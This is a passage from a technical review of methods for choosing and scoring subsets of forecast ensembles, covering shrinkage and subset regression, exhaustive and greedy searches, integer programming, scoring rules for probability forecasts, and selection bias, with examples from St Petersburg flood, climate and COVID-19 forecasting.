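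Schulz and colleagues consider this a strength when the aim is a short list of members. They see it as a weakness when there is little data and several members are accurate and similar, because the forecaster relies on a few members when averaging more would be safer. In their simulations, selecting members with LASSO and then averaging the survivors gave a squared error of 1.231, only slightly better than averaging everyone. This is one version of a method by Diebold and Shin, who applied it to forecasts of euro-area growth. Moving the whole pool's fitted weights partway towards equality gave a much lower error of 0.727.

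The effect of a penalty also depends on the values it pulls the weights towards. Ridge pulls them towards zero, so if the forecasts are deviations from the historical average, a very strong penalty turns the combined forecast into that average, the same forecast as the empty subset. If the forecaster instead penalizes each weight's distance from 1/k, a very strong penalty produces the simple average of the forecasts.

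Peña and van den Dool compared these methods on forecasts of monthly sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific. They had nine models and 21 years of past forecasts, from 1981 to 2001, with four starting months a year and six lead times. To test each year, they withheld it and two others chosen at random, leaving 18 years to estimate nine weights at each point on the map. By the formula above, estimating that many weights from so few years would more than double the error variance.

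As the theory suggests, ordinary regression seemed highly skilful on the years used to fit it but did worse than most of the individual models on withheld years. Ridge regression avoided most of this loss of skill but didn't clearly improve on the simple average, which it beat in 12 of the 24 combinations of starting month and lead time.

The team then gave the regression more data by pooling neighbouring map points and using each model's individual runs instead of their average. Ridge now beat the simple average in 83% of the combinations, and in 92% when they pooled the whole tropical Pacific. The gains were small and came mostly from the western Pacific, where the models differed most in skill.

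They also tried selecting a subset of models by dropping every model with a negative weight after a first ridge regression and refitting the rest. This beat the simple average in 42%, 75% and 83% of the combinations under the same three data arrangements, each time less often than plain ridge. When they did not pool data, the most skilful method overall weighted each model by its own past performance and ignored the correlations, in line with Smith and Wallis's advice.

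### Averaging over many subsets

Another option is to average the forecasts from many subsets, so that no single choice of subset matters much. In complete subset regression, which Elliott and colleagues propose, the forecaster fixes a size k, fits a separate regression to every subset of that size, and takes the simple average of the forecasts. With 13 members and k = 4, that means 715 regressions.

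If the predictors are uncorrelated, this is equivalent to fitting one regression with all K predictors and multiplying each coefficient by k/K. With correlated predictors the adjustment is more complicated, because the predictors included in each small regression partly substitute for the omitted ones. When the predictors are themselves forecasts, k = 1 means correcting each member separately and averaging the results, while k = K is the ordinary regression on the whole pool. Raising k therefore shifts the combination gradually from something close to a simple average to fully fitted weights.

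Elliott and colleagues tested the method on quarterly returns of American stocks above the Treasury bill rate, using 12 predictors such as inflation and the dividend yield. They made forecasts from 1965 to 2010, each based only on earlier data. Averaging the forecasts of all 66 two-predictor regressions reduced the mean squared error by 4.1% compared with using the average of past returns as the forecast. The benefit disappeared when each regression used around six predictors, and the single regression with all 12 increased the error by 16.9%.

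The 4.1% reduction in error depends on knowing in hindsight that k = 2 was best. When the team chose k each quarter from the results so far, the reduction over 1970–2010 was 1.5%. Ridge, with its penalty chosen in the same way, reduced the error by 0.7%, while LASSO increased it by 2.1%. The method's advantage over the historical average was significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that it works in real time is modest, and much weaker than the evidence against using every predictor in one regression.

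Cui, Hu and Zheng (2026) let the size of the subsets vary in *Random Subset Averaging*, first posted in 2025. Each subset includes each predictor independently with probability p, and they fit a regression to each subset. They sort the regressions into groups and combine the forecasts within each group, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. They choose the weights to fit past data closely, with a penalty for the number of predictors. They then combine the groups' forecasts in the same way. They choose p and the number of regressions by cross-validation, testing each setting on parts of the data held back from fitting.

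They tested the method on simulated data with known relations. Each method in the table had 200 cases. The correlation is between neighbouring predictors, and the numbers are mean squared distances from the true underlying value. Fixed-size subsets are a version of Elliott and colleagues' method.

| Predictors | Correlation | Random Subset Averaging | LASSO | Fixed-size subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
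| 20 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 3.12 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 3.26 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 2.59 | 3.51 | 4.16 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 1.83 |
| 300 | 0.9 | 2.58 | 4.45 | 2.80 |

With 100 or 300 predictors, Random Subset Averaging beat LASSO, and by more when the predictors were highly correlated. With 20 predictors, LASSO did better at both correlation levels. Cui and colleagues designed their method for problems with a great many predictors, and they combined raw predictors rather than finished forecasts. A pool of 13 forecasts is closer in size to the 20-predictor case, where LASSO did better.

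## How the possible subsets are searched

A forecaster who wants one subset, rather than an average over many, has to search for it. For a pool as small as St Petersburg's, a computer can try every possible subset.

### Trying every subset

A string of N binary digits can represent any subset, with 1 for each member it includes and 0 for each member it leaves out. In a pool of four, 1010 means the first and third members. Counting in binary from 0 to 2^N − 1 produces every subset exactly once, from the empty one (all zeros) to the full ensemble (all ones). Exhaustive search works as follows:

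1. Start at 0, with no best subset saved.
2. Read off which members have the digit 1.
3. Combine their forecasts for every case in the training period. For the empty subset, use the historical average.
4. Score the combined forecasts against the observations.
5. If the score is the best so far, save the subset and its score.
6. Add 1 and return to step 2, stopping after the full ensemble.

The procedure works with any way of combining members and any measure of error, and it always finds the subset with the lowest error over the training period. Fox and colleagues used it on their four smaller pools of influenza and COVID-19 models.

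### A shortcut for simple averages

Steps 3 and 4 take nearly all the time, but the computer can skip them for a simple average scored by mean squared error. The formula for the error of an average uses only the members' mean squared errors and the mean product of each pair's errors. The computer calculates these once for the whole pool and stores them in an N-by-N matrix, with the mean squared errors on the diagonal. To score a subset of k members, it adds up the entries whose row and column both belong to the subset and divides by k².

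The matrix is symmetric, so a pool of 13 members has only 91 distinct numbers (13 mean squared errors and 78 products for pairs). These are enough to score all 8,191 non-empty subsets, whether the training period has 40 cases or 40,000. Adding member j to a subset is also quick, because the sum changes only by j's mean squared error plus twice j's products with the members already there.

The shortcut does not work for mean absolute error or for medians, because their errors do not break up into squares and products of pairs. Suppose three members forecast the water level on four days. On each of the first three days, a different member is 2 cm too high and the other two are exact. On the fourth day all three are exact, so the median is exact every day. In a second pool, the three members' errors in cm are +1, +1, +1 on the first day; +1, −1, −1 on the second; −1, +1, −1 on the third; and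 −1, −1, +1 on the fourth. The median is off by 1 cm every day. The two pools have the same matrix, with 1 for each member and 0 for each pair, so no formula based on the matrix can give the median's error.

The shortcut also fails for most ways of combining and scoring probability forecasts. The logarithmic score, for example, depends on the logarithm of the combined probability, which can't be written as a sum of terms that each involve only two members. One exception is when members forecast the probability of a flood and the forecaster averages those probabilities and scores the average by squared error. The matrix then works unchanged.

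When the weights are fitted, each subset needs its own regression. The computer can still use a table of average products, this time of forecasts and outcomes, but it has to solve a new set of equations for each subset.

### When there are too many subsets

A computer that scores ten million subsets a second needs about two minutes to score every subset of a pool of 30 members, 31 hours for a pool of 40 and more than three years for a pool of 50. Searching every subset becomes impractical for much smaller pools if the forecaster has to refit a model or compute a complicated score for each subset.

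*Ensemble Pruning based on Objection Maximization with a General Distributed Framework* (2018) calls exhaustive search infeasible even for pools of moderate size. It notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large pool. This is a little too pessimistic for simple averages under squared error, because the shortcut makes pools of 20 or 30 members easy to search, and a particular large pool may be much easier than the worst case.

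The simplest way to reduce the work is to limit the size of the subsets. A pool of 13 members has only 377 subsets of one, two or three members. A pool of 81 has about 1.75 million subsets of up to four members, which is still manageable.

Another option is to score a random sample of subsets. If 300 are drawn, there is a 95% chance that at least one is among the best 1%. However, when the number of possible subsets is huge, the best 1% still includes a huge number of them, and the very best may be much better than most of these. If each member has an even chance of inclusion, a random subset of an 81-member ensemble will nearly always contain about 40 members, so the sample will miss the small subsets that the forecaster may be looking for. Drawing a separate sample for each subset size avoids this.

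### Ranking members and building subsets step by step

Ranking members takes the least work. The forecaster scores each member alone, puts them in order and combines the top few. Ranking subsets means scoring each combination as a whole, which also accounts for errors that members share.

In the following pool of four members, D and E are the most accurate but make nearly the same errors, perhaps because they are two versions of one model. The table shows the average product of each pair of members' errors, in square centimetres, with each member's mean squared error on the diagonal.

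| | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 64 | 68 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 68 | 81 | 20 | 20 |
| F | 20 | 20 | 100 | −60 |
| G | 20 | 20 | −60 | 108 |

A forecaster who picks the top two members by accuracy will choose D and E. Their average has a mean squared error of (64 + 81 + 2 × 68) / 4 = 70.3, which is worse than the 64 for D alone. The best pair is F and G, the two least accurate members, with a mean squared error of (100 + 108 − 2 × 60) / 4 = 22.

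Forward addition and backward elimination evaluate whole subsets without trying every one. Forward addition starts with the best single member and repeatedly adds whichever member gives the best enlarged subset. Backward elimination starts with the full ensemble and repeatedly removes the member whose removal leaves the best subset. Both are called greedy because they take the best immediate step and never reverse it.

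| Search | Subsets it passes through, with mean squared errors | Best subset found |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking members | D (64), DE (70.3), DEF (51.2), DEFG (33.1) | DEFG |
| Forward addition | D (64), DF (51), DFG (25.8), DEFG (33.1) | DFG |
| Backward elimination | DEFG (33.1), DFG (25.8), FG (22), F (100) | FG |
| Exhaustive search | all 15 non-empty subsets | FG |

Forward addition misses the best pair because it starts with D and cannot drop it later. Backward elimination finds the pair here, but it can fail in other cases because it cannot restore a member it has dropped. If four members forecast −4, 1, 2.5 and 4 and the true value is 0, it first drops the 4 because that brings the average closest to 0. It then cannot select −4 and 4, which average exactly 0.

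The result of a greedy search also depends on when it stops. In a toy example by Wang, Kang and Li, the forecasts are −5, 1, 2 and 4 and the true value is again 0. The three most accurate forecasts average 2.33, while −5, 1 and 4 average exactly 0. Forward addition starts with the forecast of 1, and adding any second member increases the error. A search that stops as soon as no addition helps would therefore end with a single member.

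*Pruning variable selection ensembles* (2017) avoids stopping early by adding members until none are left. This puts the whole pool in order, and the user can then decide how many to keep. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) also uses forward addition and finds that each new model reduces the error by less than the one before. The paper suggests this is because the remaining models are correlated with those already chosen.

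### Finding the best subset without trying them all

Integer quadratic programming can find the best simple average in pools far too large for exhaustive search. For a fixed size k, the unknowns are the N digits, each 0 or 1, which must add up to k. The program minimizes the sum of the matrix entries for the chosen members. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with a 2006 version for classifiers, in which the matrix counts how often two members are wrong on the same case.

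A common way to solve such problems is branch and cut. The solver splits the subsets into groups, such as those with D and those without, and calculates a lower limit on the error in each group by temporarily allowing fractions between 0 and 1. If that limit is higher than the error of a subset it has already found, it discards the whole group. (The "cuts" are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions and so tighten the limits.)

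Suppose the solver is looking for the best three of D, E, F and G and has already found DFG, with an error of 25.8. Subsets containing both D and E have an error of at least about 43, even if the third place is split between F and G. The solver can therefore discard DEF and DEG without scoring either. In a large pool, one such comparison can eliminate trillions of subsets.

The searches offer different guarantees. In the table, the pool has 13 members, and the forecaster runs each greedy search to the end and keeps the best subset found along the way.

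| Search | Non-empty subsets scored | Guarantee for the training period |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 8,191 | The best subset |
| Up to three members | 377 | The best subset of that size or smaller |
| Random sample | 300 | A 95% chance of one in the top 1% |
| Ranking members | 25 | No worse than the best member or the full ensemble |
| Forward addition | 91 | No worse than the best member or the full ensemble |
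| Backward elimination | 91 | No worse than the full ensemble |
| Integer quadratic programming | Varies | The best subset, if the solver finishes |

None of these guarantees applies to the test period. A more thorough search finds a subset with a better score on past data, but part of that score may be luck.

### Backward elimination with 800 river forecasts

In *Simplifying a hydrological ensemble prediction system with a backward greedy selection*, Brochero, Anctil and Gagné (2011) started with 800 river flow forecasts, made by feeding 50 weather forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts into each of 16 models that calculate river flow from rainfall. Running all 800 combinations every day is a burden, so they wanted a smaller ensemble that was at least as good. Their data covered ten French catchments over 17 months, from March 2005 to July 2006.

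One study removed one member at a time until 30 were left. Each run scored about 320,000 subsets, out of a possible number that has 241 digits. The study repeated the search on five portions of the data and kept the members that stayed in longest on average.

Because the ensemble provides probabilities, they judged it on a sum of five measures, including accuracy, spread and reliability. In a reliable ensemble, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They divided each measure by its value for all 800 members, so the full ensemble scores 5. Lower scores are better. During the search they gave reliability double weight.

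For forecasts nine days ahead, the chosen 30 members scored between 4.0 and 4.7 in all ten catchments. In one catchment, 200 random selections of 30 members had a median score of 6.47. The team warned that its results were optimistic because the test data probably included data used in the search.

In the second part of the study, Brochero and colleagues chose 50 members for each of 16 catchments. These smaller ensembles had 49% to 87% less error in reliability than the full ensemble. The continuous ranked probability score, which works like mean absolute error for probability forecasts, improved by only about 2%.

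Because the 50 weather forecasts are interchangeable, the useful result of the search was how many members to take from each river model. The team kept those proportions, drew the weather forecasts at random and applied the selection to forecasts one to eight days ahead. It typically beat the full ensemble in 82% of cases. In neighbouring catchments, the selections succeeded in 85% of cases. Failures were most common at one to three days ahead. These results show that a selection can transfer to other places and lead times. The tests cover the same 17 months as the search, however, so they don't show that it will keep working in later years.

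### Optimal subsets of climate models

In *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties*, Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018) searched 81 simulations from 38 climate models and 21 institutes for the subset whose simple average best matched maps of observed temperature or rainfall for 1956–2013. There are 2.12 × 10²³ subsets of size 40 alone, but an integer programming solver found the best subset of any given size within seconds.

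The best subsets were small, with 6 to 10 simulations for temperature and about 12 for rainfall. Their root mean square error was 10–20% lower than that of the full ensemble for temperature and around 12% lower for rainfall. Subsets of similar sizes did almost as well, so a user with limited computing power could choose a smaller one and lose little accuracy.

Ranking members did much worse. For temperature, the error rose as the ranked subset grew from one simulation to four, because several runs of the same model were near the top of the list. The ranked subset sometimes did worse than the average random subset. Considering independence also helped in *Optimally choosing small ensemble members to produce robust climate simulations* (2013), which aimed to reproduce statistics of a full ensemble. Measures that included independence achieved this with fewer members than measures of performance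 alone.

The best subset of one size may not contain the best subset of a smaller size. When it doesn't, a greedy search cannot find both, because it only adds members or only removes them.

Herger and colleagues tested the subsets on future climate by taking one simulation from each institute and treating each in turn as the truth. They chose the best subset of the other 20 for the training period, 1956–2013, and checked it against the "true" simulation's later climate. For average temperatures in 2071–2100, the improvement over using all 20 was almost as large as in the training period, because models that run too warm now tend to stay too warm. When they chose subsets by how well they matched past temperature trends, the improvement was large in the training period but quickly disappeared afterward. Subsets chosen on past temperatures were also hardly any better than the full 20 at predicting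 temperature change.

The choice also depends heavily on the target, and different observational datasets led to quite different subsets. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, a summary of a 2019 paper by Herger and others from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, reports that optimizing for one variable makes estimates of others worse and uncertainty ranges too narrow. Optimizing for several variables separately and merging the results avoided both problems.

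### Trimming on 103,826 time series

Wang, Kang and Li tested a search called RAD, for robustness, accuracy and diversity, on 103,826 series from three forecasting competitions. The pool consisted of versions of exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method, with 6 for yearly data and 15 for seasonal data. RAD first removes members whose absolute errors vary unusually widely. It then uses backward elimination to reduce the mean squared error of the simple average, stopping when the next removal would reduce that error by less than 5% or when two members remain.

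Pools of this size have at most 32,767 non-empty subsets, so the team could have scored every one. The 5% rule may still be useful because it keeps the search from removing members for tiny gains that could be due to chance.

RAD was compared with simpler rules on later data. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error, which is a forecast's mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast on past data. The second pool contains nine methods of different types.

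| Rule | Exponential smoothing pool | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all members | 1.570 | 1.650 |
| Robustness only | 1.533 | 1.616 |
| Accuracy only | 1.519 | 1.516 |
| Diversity only | 1.749 | 2.244 |
| RAD | 1.518 | 1.516 |

The accuracy-only rule repeatedly drops the member with the largest mean squared error, so it amounts to ranking members. It did practically as well as RAD, whereas ranking did badly with the climate simulations. One likely reason for the difference is that the climate archive contained many near-copies of good models. Another is that Wang, Kang and Li chose each subset using a period only as long as the forecast, which meant 6 values for a yearly series and 18 for a monthly one. So few values give only a rough estimate of which errors members share.

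Trimming did not help in every case. On the M3 competition series, RAD had an error of 1.399 with the exponential smoothing pool, compared with 1.387 for keeping every member.

Wang, Kang and Li suggest using the ratio of the pool's diversity term to its members' average squared error to decide whether to consider diversity. They recommend trimming on accuracy alone if the ratio is below 0.2 and using RAD if it is above 0.5. Even among the quarter of series with the highest ratios, RAD beat accuracy-only trimming in only 50.5% of the cases where the two rules chose different subsets.

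## How a subset is scored, and why the best score flatters

A search returns the subset with the best score on past data. A different measure of error, or a different set of dates, may produce a different subset. The chosen subset's score on the data used to select it usually overstates how well it will do later.

### A flood forecast that is right but early

Kovalchuk and colleagues judged flood forecasts by mean absolute error and by dynamic time warping, which stretches time to align two curves before comparing them. Suppose the water level, measured every six hours, was 0, 0, 3 and 0 metres above normal, and the forecast was 0, 3, 0 and 0. The forecast has the right peak height but puts the peak six hours too early.

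Dynamic time warping works as follows:

1. Match the first value of one curve with the first of the other, and the last with the last.
2. Match every value in between with at least one value in the other curve. Matches may not cross, so time can stretch but never run backwards.
3. Add up the absolute differences between matched values.
4. Find the set of matches with the lowest total, which is the warping distance.

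A computer finds the lowest total by filling in a grid, with observations o as rows and forecasts f as columns:

total(i, j) = |o_i − f_j| + the smallest of total(i−1, j), total(i, j−1) and total(i−1, j−1).

In the example, the forecast's first zero matches the first two observed zeros, its 3 matches the observed 3, and its last two zeros match the last observed zero. The warping distance is therefore 0, although the mean absolute error is (0 + 3 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 1.5 metres.

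| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Warping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Right peak, six hours early (0, 3, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 0 |
| Low peak, on time (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| No peak (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 3 |

The early forecast has a higher mean absolute error than a forecast with no flood at all, because it is wrong once when it predicts a peak that does not come and again when it misses the real one. It still gets a perfect score on warping distance. Neither ranking suits an operator who has to close flood gates on time. Closing them six hours early stops shipping and lets the Neva raise the water behind them by about 15 cm, but closing six hours late could flood the city. On a longer record, early and late peaks can both have a warping distance of 0. A forecaster can limit the problem by allowing matches only between times that are close together.

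Kovalchuk and colleagues consider the choice of measure an open question that depends on the task. They used six measures, including the errors in the peak's height and timing, to test a way of correcting forecast flood peaks. But they judged their selection of subsets by warping distance, so the average improvement from selection does not show that the chosen subsets predicted the timing of floods better.

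### Scores for probability forecasts

Forecasters who issue probabilities usually want a proper score, one on which they can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. One such score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A forecast that gave the outcome a 20% chance scores ln 0.2 = −1.6, and one that gave it 5% scores −3.0, which is worse. A forecast that gave it no chance scores minus infinity. The organizers of an American influenza forecasting challenge therefore cut the score off at −10, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the score is then no longer proper.

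Many epidemic forecasts consist of intervals, to which the log score does not apply. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 100 to 150 cm for the water level. Here α = 0.2, so each centimetre outside the interval adds 10 points to the score. If the water reaches 130 cm, the score is 50, the width of the interval. If it reaches 160 cm, the score is 50 + 10 × 10 = 150. A wider interval of 90 to 165 cm would score 75 in both cases.

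The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the error of the median forecast m, where y is the outcome:

weighted interval score = (½ |y − m| + sum of (α/2) × interval score for each interval) / (K + ½).

The American and European COVID-19 hubs collected 11 intervals and a median for each forecast. The weighted interval score is in the units of the data, and for a forecast with only a median it equals the absolute error. Fox and colleagues used the weighted interval score for four of their pools and the log score for their 23-member influenza pool.

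These two scores can also rank forecasts differently. In an example by Bracher and colleagues, forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. F has the better log score, −9.37 against −9.69, because its distribution gives 190 slightly more probability. G has the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3, because its quantiles are mostly closer to 190. These last two figures come from the 2022 *Correction* to their paper. If the forecasts were for hospital beds, G would arguably have been more useful, because a hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit situations in which a single badly misguided forecast has severe consequences.

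### Comparing subsets on the same dates

Forecasters often fail to submit forecasts for some dates. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of models submitting forecasts of American deaths grew from four in April 2020 to an average of 41 a week in the first ten months of 2021. Weighted interval scores, where lower is better, tend to be lower when case numbers are low, so a subset that mostly covers weeks with few cases will look better than it is.

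In the following example, subset Y has no forecasts for the busy weeks.

| | Score in two quiet weeks | Score in two busy weeks | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset X | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Subset Y | 12 | none | 12 |
| Baseline | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Y has by far the best plain average, yet it did worse than X in every week they shared. Pairwise relative scores correct for this by comparing two candidates only on forecasts that both made. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the method. For each pair, the forecaster divides one candidate's average score on the shared forecasts by the other's. The forecaster then takes the geometric mean of each candidate's ratios to get its relative score, and divides that by the baseline's relative score. If each candidate also gets a ratio of 1 for the comparison with itself, X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.6, so X has the better,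 lower score.

The method cannot show how a model would have done on the dates it missed. Becker and colleagues found that models forecasting COVID-19 deaths in Europe were slightly more likely to drop out in the week after a poor run.

A subset is also harder to score than a single model, because it is incomplete whenever any member's forecast is missing. Becker and colleagues scored a subset only if all its members were available together for at least half of the study period. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox and colleagues combined whichever of the subset's members had submitted a forecast. This is closer to what happens in real time, but the score then partly reflects the performance of smaller subsets. The effect was small in their study because they included only models that had submitted at least 90% of the forecasts.

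Even a few missing forecasts can change a ranking. In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) compared ten models that forecast American COVID-19 deaths. BPagano-RtDriven had submitted every forecast, and Karlen-pypm 93.6% of them. When they replaced each missing score with the worst score for the same date, place and horizon, BPagano-RtDriven came first with an average score of 40.2, just ahead of Karlen-pypm's 41.2. When they ignored missing forecasts, Karlen-pypm came first with 33.1 and BPagano-RtDriven fell to third.

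### Correcting for the number of members

Weather centres often run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the runs, called members, as random draws from a distribution of possible outcomes. Ordinary scores for these ensembles depend on the number of members and can reward the wrong distribution. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) gives an example in which an event has a 1 in 4 chance of happening and the ensemble has one member, which forecasts yes or no. If the member comes from the correct distribution, it forecasts yes a quarter of the time and has an average squared error of 3/8. A member that always forecasts no has a lower average squared error, 1/4, although its forecast implies that the event is impossible.

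A fair score is one that random draws from the correct distribution can expect to do best on. For members x1 to xN and outcome y, the ordinary continuous ranked probability score is

(average of |x − y| over the members) − (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all ordered pairs) / (2N²).

The fair version replaces N² with N(N − 1). With two members at 10 and 20 cm and an outcome of 15 cm, the first term is 5 and the sum over pairs is 20. The ordinary score is therefore 5 − 20/8 = 2.5, and the fair score is 5 − 20/4 = 0.

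The difference matters when comparing ensembles of different sizes. If all members are independent draws from the correct distribution, an ensemble of four has an expected ordinary score about 16% worse than an ensemble of 13, but their expected fair scores are equal. The ordinary score also rewards too little spread. Ferro calculates that when the correct standard deviation is 1, an ensemble of two scores best with a standard deviation of 0.38 and an ensemble of eight with 0.79. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) finds that the log score, or ignorance score, rewards too much spread instead. The paper's correction to the log score is exact only if the members follow a normal distribution.

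Fair scores are right for someone who tests a model with a few runs and plans to use many more later. They are less suitable for choosing which members to issue. *Ensemble forecasts*, the guide to the scoring package scoringrules, explains that people generally have to base decisions on the members they receive, so the package scores those by default.

The correction also assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution. Different models, such as the 13 for St Petersburg, don't meet this assumption. Ferro shows that for some kinds of dependence between members, the only fair scores are useless because they ignore the forecast. Roberts (2026) studied members adjusted by a post-processing method that uses the ensemble's own average, in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*. Tuning the method to the supposedly fair score produced ensembles with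 too much spread.

*Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 200-member ensemble with a 10-member benchmark. The 200 members did not meet the fair score's assumptions, so the team reduced them to 10 quantiles and used the ordinary score. Both ensembles then had 10 values, but the comparison probably still favours the larger one, because 10 quantiles of 200 members describe a distribution better than 10 random draws do.

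### Why the best of many scores is too good

Even with a suitable measure and complete data, the best score among many is partly luck. The following example shows how selection bias arises:

1. Suppose the 13 St Petersburg models give 8,192 candidate subsets, and every one has a long-run mean absolute error of exactly 8 cm. The size of the error varies from forecast to forecast with a standard deviation of 6 cm.
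2. Over a training period of 36 independent forecasts, a candidate's average error has a standard error of 6/√36 = 1 cm. Most candidates will therefore score between 7 and 9 cm.
3. A few will score much better by chance. If the candidates' scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of 8,192 will on average be about 3.8 standard errors better than its true value, at 4.2 cm.
4. The forecaster adopts this subset and expects errors of 4.2 cm. The luck does not carry over, and in the test period the errors average 8 cm.

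The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 13 single members would look 1.7 standard errors better than it is, and the best of 78 pairs would look 2.4 standard errors better. A longer record reduces the bias by shrinking the standard error. With 900 forecasts, the best of the 8,192 subsets would score about 7.2 cm.

In practice, the bias is smaller than 3.8 standard errors because subsets overlap. Two subsets that share most of their members have similar chance errors in their scores, and an error shared by all candidates does not affect which one scores best. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the expected bias falls to 3.8 × √(1 − 0.9), or 1.2 standard errors.

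Candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the candidates' true errors vary as much as the chance errors in their scores, and both are independent and normally distributed, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is real. Despite selection bias, the chosen subset may therefore be better than the full ensemble, even if it performs much worse than its training score suggests.

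The standard error is easy to underestimate because forecast errors on neighbouring dates resemble each other. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, compared two versions of an economic model. Allowing for this dependence roughly doubled the uncertainty band around the improvement of one version over the other.

### Ways to check the winner

The simplest way to remove the bias is to score the chosen subset once, on a test period that wasn't used to choose it. Luck in the training period cannot improve that score. But the test period uses up data that could have improved the choice, and a short one gives an imprecise score. In the flood example, 12 test forecasts would give a standard error of 1.7 cm. Comparing the subset with the full ensemble on the same dates is more precise, since a difficult storm usually worsens both scores. If the forecaster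 dislikes the result and tries another subset, the test period becomes part of the training data.

Time-ordered validation makes better use of a short record. At each date, the forecaster chooses a subset using only forecasts that have already been verified, applies it to the next forecast and records the error. Withholding random dates would be misleading for St Petersburg, because consecutive forecasts overlap and the same flood could appear in both the training and the withheld data. The average of these time-ordered errors measures the selection procedure, not any particular subset. Selection bias returns if the forecaster tries dozens of procedures, with different window lengths or error measures, and reports the best.

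Information criteria take a different approach and penalize large subsets. In 2001, Swanson and Zeng proposed using them to decide which forecasts to include in a regression. One common choice, the Schwarz criterion, scores every subset by

T × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(T),

where T is the number of cases and k the number of fitted weights, and selects the lowest total. With 40 cases, adding a member is worthwhile only if it reduces the training error by about 9%. This guards against fitting too many weights, but not against searching too many subsets. The 1,716 subsets of six St Petersburg models all get the same penalty, so among them the criterion simply picks the one with the lowest training error. For simple averages, which have no fitted weights, there is nothing to penalize.

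Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, does take the size of the search into account. It tests whether the best candidate's lead over a benchmark, such as the full ensemble, is larger than luck would explain:

1. Calculate each subset's average improvement over the full ensemble, and note the largest.
2. Draw a new sample of dates from the record, in blocks of neighbouring dates, and recalculate every subset's improvement.
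3. Subtract each subset's original improvement, which leaves only chance variation, and note the largest remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. If the remainder rarely reaches the original lead, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Each new sample uses the same dates for every subset, so the test automatically accounts for overlap between subsets. A positive result means that at least one subset probably beats the full ensemble, but it does not reliably show by how much. Adding many poor subsets can also keep the test from detecting a good one.

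Pohle and colleagues instead calculate uncertainty bands that cover all comparisons at once. The simplest version, the Bonferroni band, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 8,192 comparisons at 95% confidence, each band would extend about 4.5 standard errors either way, compared with about 2 for a single comparison. Another version, called sup-t, accounts for correlations between scores and can be narrower. In the economic example, the improvement started at 15% and was positive at every horizon, but was statistically significant only for the first three quarters ahead. In their simulations, sup-t bands tended to be too narrow when there were many scores and strong dependence over time, as there are when a forecaster searches thousands of subsets on a short record.

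Hansen and others introduced the model confidence set in 2011 as a way to keep every subset that might be the best. The forecaster starts with all the subsets and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the forecaster drops the worst subset and tests again, stopping when the data no longer show a difference. The subsets that remain should include the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. On a short record, thousands may remain. If the full ensemble is among them, the data provide no clear reason to abandon it.

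### Scoring a member by what it adds

A forecaster can also use the scores of all subsets to judge individual members. Kim and colleagues do this by adapting the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. For each subset without a given member, they calculate how much adding that member improves the score. They average these improvements over subsets of the same size and then average across sizes. They leave out the empty subset because it makes no forecast to score.

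The pool of D, E, F and G from the discussion of searches illustrates this. D and E were accurate but made similar errors, while F and G were less accurate but their errors tended to cancel. The table gives improvements in the mean squared error of the simple average.

| Member | Own mean squared error | Average improvement across all subsets | Improvement when added to the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
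| D | 64 | 11.6 | −5.4 |
| E | 81 | 6.9 | −7.3 |
| F | 100 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| G | 108 | 26.5 | 18.2 |

The two least accurate members add the most. D and E help on average, mainly because they improve forecasts that otherwise use only F or G, but they make the full ensemble worse.

Kim and colleagues applied both calculations to their ten COVID-19 models, using forecasts for 50 states from November 2020 to November 2022. They scored simple averages of the models' quantiles with the weighted interval score. More accurate models generally added more to the ensemble, so individual accuracy was a reasonable but imperfect guide. Karlen-pypm ranked second on accuracy when the team gave it the worst score for each missing forecast, but it still added the most.

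Occasionally, an inaccurate model improved the ensemble most. For deaths in Massachusetts in the week ending 25 December 2021, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had the worst score of nine models but improved the ensemble most. Its forecast was much too high, and all the others were too low. That week was chosen as an illustration, and over all of 2021 the more accurate models in Massachusetts tended to improve the ensemble more.

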